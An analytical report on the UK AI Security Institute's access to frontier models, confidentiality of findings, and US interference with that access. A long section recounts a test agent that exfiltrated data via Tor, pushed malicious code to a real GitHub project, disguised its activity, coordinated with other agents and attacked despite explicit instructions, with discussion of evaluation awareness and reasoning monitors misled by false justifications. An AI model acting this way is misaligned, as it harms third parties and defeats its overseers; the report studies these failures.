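AISI would need much more influence to get a company to delay a release than to fix a fault, since a delay costs the company sales and gives its rivals time. There seems to be no public case of a company postponing a launch because AISI asked, though companies could have done so quietly, and AISI might not have wanted to publicise it.

The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best-known test of AISI's influence. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, the minister said that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both models before release. A peer then alleged that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer asked for a law that would let AISI delay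 or prevent such launches.

The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that AISI had tested the models, that the government had advised British companies about the risks, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. Another peer asked whether ministers had checked that Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak that threatened cyber security, and suggested that the company had at first seemed reluctant. The minister did not answer the question, but said that AISI had "great relationships with frontier developers" and gave them feedback.

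The exchange therefore does not establish the most important fact, which is whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses before the launch. AISI may have found them and Anthropic may have fixed them in time, which would be consistent with the repairs it made in 2025. In that case, the release would be a success for AISI, because the public received a safer model and there was no longer any reason to delay it.

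Anthropic may also have judged the remaining faults tolerable. Testers had found ways past the safeguards on every system AISI examined, so a company that waited for perfect safeguards would never release a model. The jailbreaks may have been slow to carry out or easy to notice. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 5 nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, which suggests it still considered the basic design sound.

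Both accounts are open to doubt. If the testing period was as short as the MP Charlie Maynard claimed in July, AISI may not have had time to check any repairs. It is also harder to defend calling a risk tolerable when the fault concerns dangerous substances, since a single successful misuse could do great damage. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing each serious weakness that AISI reported, what the company did about it, and whether AISI tested the result.

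The peer also assumed, by saying "regardless", that AISI had objected. Nobody in the exchange claimed that AISI had asked Anthropic to wait, so Anthropic could have released Fable 5 without rejecting any advice. The release is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic ignored AISI, though there is good evidence here that AISI has little role when a model is released.

The US response shows what legal power adds. British testers had seen both models before the public did, but by the time of the debate the US government had made Anthropic withdraw them. One peer understood that the US had acted under existing legislation because of security flaws. The British minister could only tell the House that the government was "in touch with the US Government" and monitoring the situation.

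### Influence at home and abroad

AISI has more influence over the British government. The minister in the Lords linked the risks of Mythos and Fable to the advice that the government and the NCSC gave to companies and regulators. The NCSC and AISI also published guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI. Much of the advice was ordinary good practice, because basic precautions can also make the new models less effective.

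In April, the month of AISI's first Mythos results, ministers directly warned business leaders that new models could do work that once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The timing suggests a link with AISI's tests, although there were already other public signs that models could do such work.

Zero Energy led to a similar warning. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. A hospital or council can act on this warning without OpenAI's consent. The NCSC could have issued the same warning later if AISI had obtained the model after release.

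Influence over policy has not yet led to influence over companies. In the statement accompanying his four principles, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's independent evaluations. The third principle could eventually put outside experts inside the companies, which would be a large change, but it is still a proposal for an international negotiation that will run through 2027. In the meantime, the companies can decide how far to follow it. When Byrne asked whether they would accept the principles, Burnham replied that he had spoken to them and that some were worried too.

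Other governments have taken an interest in AISI because it can test models that they can't. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April that many countries wanted to learn from its evaluation of Mythos Preview. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Britain also promised to publish best practice on evaluating models in July. Kendall was not a neutral judge of British prestige, but there is some independent reason to believe her. The UK government has announced a formal agreement between AISI and its Australian counterpart, and AISI shares methods with research bodies in other major economies.

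This gives Britain a credible role in writing standards, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Such influence is much weaker than control over the companies or their home government. AISI's standing abroad also depends partly on its access, so it would be less unusual if companies gave the same early versions of their models to several governments or stopped giving them to Britain.

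### What it costs the state

The government's spending on this work is hard to determine. Burnham's office announced another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI's share of these sums is unclear. They may also overlap with the £120 million that the Treasury announced for AISI in October, so adding the figures together could count some money twice.

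Running the models is cheap. If the median costs were typical, all the successful Zero Energy runs used less than $7,000 of computing in total. Most of the money must go to building tests and paying people who know how to attack a secure network. The tests are also quickly becoming too easy for the models. AISI can still add defenders to Zero Energy and try other companies' models on it, but the test can no longer show whether the next OpenAI model is better at breaking in. AISI will have to build a harder test just to keep ministers as well informed as they are now.

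The staff who do this could otherwise be strengthening the government's own defences. Instead, they spend some of their time finding faults for companies that get this valuable work for free and could afford to pay for it. This is probably still a good use of public money, since a fault in a widely used model can harm many people.

AISI's position can also weaken its accountability. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September asking for a meeting to be arranged urgently. It had first asked in July, and AISI had not confirmed a meeting in almost two months. An overloaded diary during a change of departments may explain the delay. Still, MPs rely on AISI to tell them about models they can't examine themselves, and a delay leaves them with only the companies' and the minister's accounts.

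AISI's findings also expose ministers to political blame for launches they may have had no power to stop. Once AISI has found a serious weakness, ministers can no longer plead ignorance if someone exploits it. The peer who raised Fable 5 used AISI's good work as an argument against the government in this way.

The largest drawback for the government is that it depends on the companies' goodwill. This may make AISI reluctant to criticise them, and it leaves gaps in what ministers know. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other developers' models, but the government cannot yet use the range to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google. The same problem came up in the House of Commons when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham, the prime minister, about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.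 According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, but AISI had not seen one of the models most likely to pose them.

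## Confidentiality and the publication of findings

AISI knows much more about unreleased models than it tells Parliament or the public. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because no company would show a product before launch to testers who might describe it to its rivals. But AISI is a public body, and its findings are worth less if it can publish only the ones companies don't mind. The terms governing what it may publish are only partly public.

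### The terms of access

The government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are statements of intention, so a binding duty to keep a company's secrets would have to come from somewhere else. The most obvious source is a separate non-disclosure agreement. English law can also oblige people who receive information in confidence to protect it, even if they have signed nothing. So AISI probably has a legal duty to protect details such as the design of a company's filters, whatever the terms of its agreements.

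AISI has described one set of terms itself. After AI agents took unauthorised actions in its tests in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic both investigated. According to AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts of what the model wrote and did. A larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. These terms do not cover who could change or block the report.

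METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, provides clearer evidence about publication rights. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and discloses what the company could remove from its work. Anthropic could veto the whole of METR's review of its section on misalignment (AI acting against its developer's intentions), according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company did not use the veto. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

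METR had better terms for two documents it published on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both explain that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. But METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed material.

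| METR's publication | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October | Veto the review, or remove any part of it | Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's review of the section on automated research, 5 November | Remove non-public information | METR described every removal that was important to its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Remove non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

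AISI's terms may be quite different from METR's. A company that tried to censor a government report would be taking a political risk, though AISI needs the companies' cooperation as much as METR does. METR's terms and AISI's position suggest that companies can most likely ask AISI to remove trade secrets and correct mistakes, but would find it much harder to get a veto over its conclusions. AISI could settle the question by publishing its standard terms with the commercial details removed.

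AISI could also copy METR's practice of disclosing removals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Such a statement reveals no confidential information and helps readers judge how far to trust the published evidence.

### Reasons for secrecy

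Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators see the information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Both reasons apply to AISI's work. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes it, and possibly afterwards if similar ones still work. News of an unreleased model could help a rival time its own launch. AISI also has its own secrets. If a full description of a cyber range ended up in companies' training data, the next model might already have learned the solution. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore hide the range's code name. They also hide the identities of the people the model targeted.

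These reasons justify different periods of secrecy. A model's existence is no longer secret once it goes on sale, but a training method may stay valuable for years. Keeping an unreleased model secret is therefore not a reason to withhold a test result long after launch, though a company may still have reason to withhold a result that would reveal something about its methods or help an attacker.

### The "running commentary" answer

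On 2 January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google's Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or disclose which models AISI could use, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

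Seven weeks earlier, on 26 November 2025, AISI had published results on its website from tests of three Claude models, including a "pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5". The minister was therefore declining to confirm something AISI had already announced, at least in Anthropic's case.

Ministers have some reason to refuse to comment on any company. If they confirmed access to one company's model and declined to comment on another's, people would guess that the second company had refused access. Refusing to comment on all of them protects the companies that don't cooperate as well as those that do, and it may also keep a hesitant company in talks. But the public has a strong interest in knowing which companies refuse access.

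The government gave up much of this secrecy in July, when Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave early access to their main models. That answer encouraged the speculation about xAI and Meta that the January answer had avoided. No obvious harm followed, so it seems ministers can name cooperating companies without endangering a product or its secrets, at least when those companies are willing to be named.

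Members of the public can also request AISI's agreements and test results under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, because AISI is part of a government department. The Act's exemptions closely match the minister's reasons. A department can withhold information if disclosure would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests, or if withholding it is necessary for national security, but in both cases it must weigh the public interest. A separate exemption protects information supplied by an outsider, but only if disclosure would be a breach of confidence that the supplier could take to court.

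Departments usually consult a company before releasing its information, but the company does not make the decision, so the terms of access could be released even if it objects. The government could probably defend withholding the details of a filter, but a clause that lets a company delay a report would be harder to describe as a trade secret.

### From anonymous results to named models

AISI's first large set of results, published in May 2024, covered five models and identified them only by colours. The results showed that all five were easy to jailbreak. Without the models' names, customers couldn't use the findings to choose between products, and other researchers couldn't repeat the tests on the same models. But withholding the names allowed AISI to publish early without singling out a company whose cooperation it had only just secured.

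Since then, AISI has named the models it tested in some publications but not in others. It named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in its joint tests with the American institute in late 2024. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 pooled its results, weeks after AISI had named three Claude models in its post on alignment. In April 2026 AISI named Mythos Preview.

AISI was already naming models in its results well before the summer of 2026. But most of those results showed what a model could do if told to attack a network, and companies often publish such results themselves. In August, AISI named two companies whose models had taken actions that nobody had told them to take, and that affected people who had not agreed to take part.

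### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* described how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had been trying to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

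AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent rather than separate attacks. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed them.

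AISI accepted a large share of the responsibility. It had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

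These mistakes don't fully excuse the model. Some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as AISI intended. The outcome also depended partly on luck and on other people's caution. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

AISI did not name the other five models in its post, possibly because one or more of them may have been unreleased. Customers learned which two models had misbehaved, but the companies that made the five that stayed within their limits got no credit.

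In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" and said it looked forward to working with AISI on the investigation. The response directed attention to how AISI had run the test, which was fair given AISI's own admissions, but it avoided the question of why Anthropic's model had behaved so much worse than the others.

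### The two reports of 23 October

AISI and Anthropic each tried to answer that question in reports they published on the same day. AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. During the incident, the model called the people it was targeting "personas".

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by changing the information given to the model. When an agent works for a long time, its software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

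With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A sincere mistake about the maintainer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model looks for grounds to believe its plan is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. AISI compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison. This is also a problem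 for companies that monitor their agents by reading their reasoning, because a monitor may accept a false justification.

Other models had milder versions of the same fault. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they stated that an attack would harm real people. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The result depends somewhat on what the models are asked. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap between words and behaviour in just three models, all Anthropic's.

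The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated. AISI's report suggests that awareness of the test "may" explain part of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 mentioned it more often in its reasoning. Anthropic presumably gave more credit to training.

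Both explanations could be partly true, and AISI put its own cautiously, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. It still matters a lot. If better training explains the improvement, customers can expect Opus 5.5 to behave well at work, but if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. AISI had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it left out of this comparison because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

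The reports also differ in emphasis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and that these actions affected real people and organisations. It examines the most serious transcript in depth and then the other eight, and states early on that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI focused more on what the case implies for other models. It built a further evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour is across eight recent models, and found that others besides Mythos 5 attacked outsiders.

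Anthropic calls AISI's report independent, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent too. The two teams shared and discussed their findings before publishing, and AISI relied on access to the models' full reasoning. They still reached different conclusions on a commercially important point, and AISI published its own conclusion. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a third review.

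### Whether AISI can publish findings that harm a company

The case is good evidence that AISI can embarrass a company that gives it access. AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI within a week of discovering the problem. Its October report was in some ways more damaging than the first, because it showed that Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to attack, and it cast doubt on a flattering explanation for Opus 5.5's good behaviour.

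AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, though, since the attack on outsiders came from its own systems. Before publishing, it had to tell GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and it worked with GitHub to notify the affected users. Any of them could have gone to the press. AISI would have looked much worse if the story had come out that way, so it had a strong reason of its own to publish, whatever Anthropic wanted.

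The timing also made disclosure less damaging for the companies, because by August a company could present a report like AISI's as another example of an industry-wide problem. eWeek notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that Meta reported on 6 August that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service during a private firm's test. Anthropic had also found incidents in which Claude had internet access by mistake after being told that it had none. It gave METR eight weeks of access to investigate them and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information.

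AISI's August post does not mention whether Anthropic or OpenAI read it before publication. If they read it and asked for no important changes, that would be reassuring about the companies, while publication without their review would be better evidence of AISI's freedom to publish. Both models had already been released, so publication did not threaten a launch.

A serious flaw in a model due for release the following week would be a harder test. The company would have much more to lose, and it could plausibly argue that publishing the flaw would help attackers. The public would probably hear about a dispute over publication only if AISI won it. The allegations made about Fable 5 in the House of Lords in June came closer to this situation, and the minister neither confirmed nor denied what AISI had found.

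### What Parliament can find out

MPs could learn more than the public does if AISI briefed them in private, but even arranging a meeting has been difficult. By September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee had been trying to meet AISI for almost two months. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the date AISI had finally offered fell during the party conference recess, when members would be away.

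Byrne, who chairs the committee, described the meeting as central to its inquiry into AI and work and asked for a reply by 15 September. He complained about the delay but did not accuse AISI of hiding anything. But AISI withholds a lot from the public, for good reasons, so it should be quick to meet the MPs who scrutinise it, since they can hear evidence in private.

Byrne raised secrecy again at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, telling Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A later letter shows that the evaluator was METR. The document was its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

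METR reports that, before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. METR adds that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other experts try their own interpretations, though it would not have produced a clear answer.

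An example from the same work shows what readers can lose. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was. METR agreed in its review that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

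Confidentiality also makes safety standards harder to develop. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop them while relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on what the accounts should contain. AI evaluators have no such agreement, and they will find it harder to reach one if each sees evidence that the others can't discuss. AISI's dispute with Anthropic over Opus 5.5 was useful because both sides published enough for others to join in.

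Byrne asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company refused on 4 December. According to *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), it gave the same reason it had given METR, that public disclosure could help other developers. Byrne replied the same day that Anthropic's response reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which had voluntarily given METR access and, by Byrne's own account, had called the findings serious and broadly agreed with them.

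Byrne's other point is much stronger, because a reason for keeping information from competitors is not a reason for keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but Anthropic could let a few members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

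## How the US government interrupted British access in 2026

AISI depends on the US government as well as on the companies, because American developers make most of the models it wants to test. This dependence caused little trouble while the British and American institutes were testing models together. But between June and October 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, and then reportedly dropped the request. The companies have said almost nothing about the request, so most public information about it comes from unnamed officials.

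### The export controls of June

The US government had already begun to expand its own testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, and that its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had updated terms.

On 2 June the White House published an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the order called for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share powerful new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order also said this would not become a "licensing regime". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that American officials would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and that the threshold for including a model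 is classified.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, directed the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Lutnick was using export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company suspended access for all its customers rather than try to separate Americans from everyone else.

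The dispute was partly about a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic suggested it was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The directive's literal wording also covered AISI's British staff, though it isn't clear whether they lost access in practice. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked for an exemption for Britain. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph report in which a source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone at once.

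The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. According to ITPro, Anthropic ended the dispute by tightening its safeguards and offering the government more early access. British testers had access to Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when its agents began attacking outsiders during AISI's cyber tests.

The administration was gentler with OpenAI. In late June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, which cites a source saying that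 the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. AISI still tested GPT-5.6 before its launch in July, so the limit on early customers did not shut out British testers at that stage.

### Two launches in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to offer the model to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Customers could apply through a programme for cyber defenders or through one for life scientists that Anthropic had developed with the US government.

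About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access, so this part of the story no longer depends on unnamed sources. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Several outlets said the company had bypassed AISI for the first time, though it had probably done so earlier with Claude 3.

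AISI lost less in practice than the headlines suggested, because it could use Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, from launch day like any other customer. But those safeguards would have limited its tests, and testing after launch would have been too late to influence the release.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, on 3 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested Astra "before public release". AISI did so within days of missing the chance to test another company's most powerful model. The spokesperson said AISI continued to collaborate closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and did not criticise Anthropic or disclose how long AISI had spent on Astra.

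On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Andy Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York.

### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. That office had also helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

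The senior official gave Politico two reasons. One was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The other was that the developers are American, and that having the US review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Because an official on each side supported it, the White House almost certainly made the request, but nobody has published its text or date. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet received a reply from the White House.

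It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took it to include the models launched on 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI in a month. If Kelly is right, the White House must have made its request before that date, since it would make little sense to ask a company to hold back a model already on sale. Other accounts referred only to "new models", which could mean later ones.

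AISI kept working on the American models it already had. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. The White House request evidently did not stop AISI from publishing unwelcome results about an American product.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relayed that companies could now give AISI early access without going against the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds, citing the Telegraph, that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change.

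Narayan may well have made the difference, but his task was also easier than Starmer's had been in June. Narayan was asking on behalf of a small group of government testers, whereas Starmer had wanted the US to exempt a whole country while American officials were worried about a specific flaw. American policy was changing in other ways. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters took the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work.

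According to Butcher, the reversal restored access to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so either the White House had asked more companies than Politico reported, or the Telegraph was describing AISI's usual partners.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the White House had already asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

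| Event | Evidence that it happened | What the companies said |
|---|---|---|
| The US suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June | The directive, quoted by RUSI | Anthropic complied but played down the flaw |
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September | The Financial Times' sources, and later AISI's director | Anthropic announced that only US organisations had access, but did not explain why AISI was left out |
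| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September | A Cabinet Office statement to ITPro | OpenAI's safety overview mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| The White House asked companies to hold back new models | Unnamed officials in both governments, and one other unnamed person | Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report of 11 October | Neither company immediately replied to Reuters |

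### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Butcher writes that the White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but also dates the order to September, and Anthropic released the model on September 1. The order could have caused that decision only if the White House acted on or before the day of the launch, more than three weeks before Politico found out.

That is quite possible. The senior official described an existing policy, and Anthropic made clear in its announcement that it was consulting the US government about who else could have the model. The EU's experience also supports this explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but still did not have Mythos 5.1. If foreign governments in general were waiting,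 Anthropic's decision probably had little to do with Britain or AISI in particular.

If American policy covered every new frontier model, AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra needs explaining, particularly because OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for its hacking ability. The official may have meant that US testers should go first, not that they should be the only ones to test a model before release. OpenAI could have shown Astra to the US government in August and to AISI shortly afterwards. This reading would also explain how AISI saw Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their launches, since both came out after the June executive order had promised American officials the first look.

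But this explanation doesn't work as well for Mythos 5.1. American organisations were already using the model on 1 September, so the US government had presumably finished any review it wanted to do before release, and Anthropic could have given the model to AISI. Making sure that "US systems are secure" could also mean letting American defenders use Mythos 5.1 to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks before anyone abroad had it, which would take longer than a review. Anthropic was offering the model to such defenders.

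The White House may also have treated the two companies differently, or they may have responded differently to the same message. Anthropic had more reason to be careful. In June it had lost its two best models to a government directive, and RUSI reports that the US had also designated it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. A company in that position might hold back a model without waiting for an explicit request. OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 but had faced nothing comparable.

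Another possibility is that Anthropic was worried about AISI's security. In July Mythos 5 escaped the limits of AISI's tests and attacked real people's software, and Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. AISI did not publish an account of its main security changes until 1 October, a month after Mythos 5.1 came out. Security concerns could have made Anthropic more willing to wait, but nobody with direct knowledge seems to have given them as the reason. Concerns about AISI also can't explain why ENISA did not have the model.

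According to the Financial Times, British officials had a broader worry that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. Such a shift is hard to tell apart from simple compliance, because in both cases a company keeps its model in the United States and says little. AISI's access to Astra suggests that the shift had not reached the whole industry.

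Anthropic most likely held Mythos 5.1 back because of the US government, whether officials had asked it to or it expected them to object. Either company could resolve much of the uncertainty by disclosing when it received the request and what it was asked to do.

### How a request can work without legal force

Butcher wrote that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Politico wrote that it had asked them to. Nobody has produced an order. An administration official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", but a company would still have found it hard to refuse.

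The June directive had shown what the government could do to an uncooperative company. With one letter, the commerce secretary took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. The letter prohibited access by foreign nationals, and AISI's testers are foreign nationals. A company could therefore see the danger of giving them an unreleased model without any threat from the White House. RUSI observes that the previews companies offer voluntarily under the executive order "can also be commanded".

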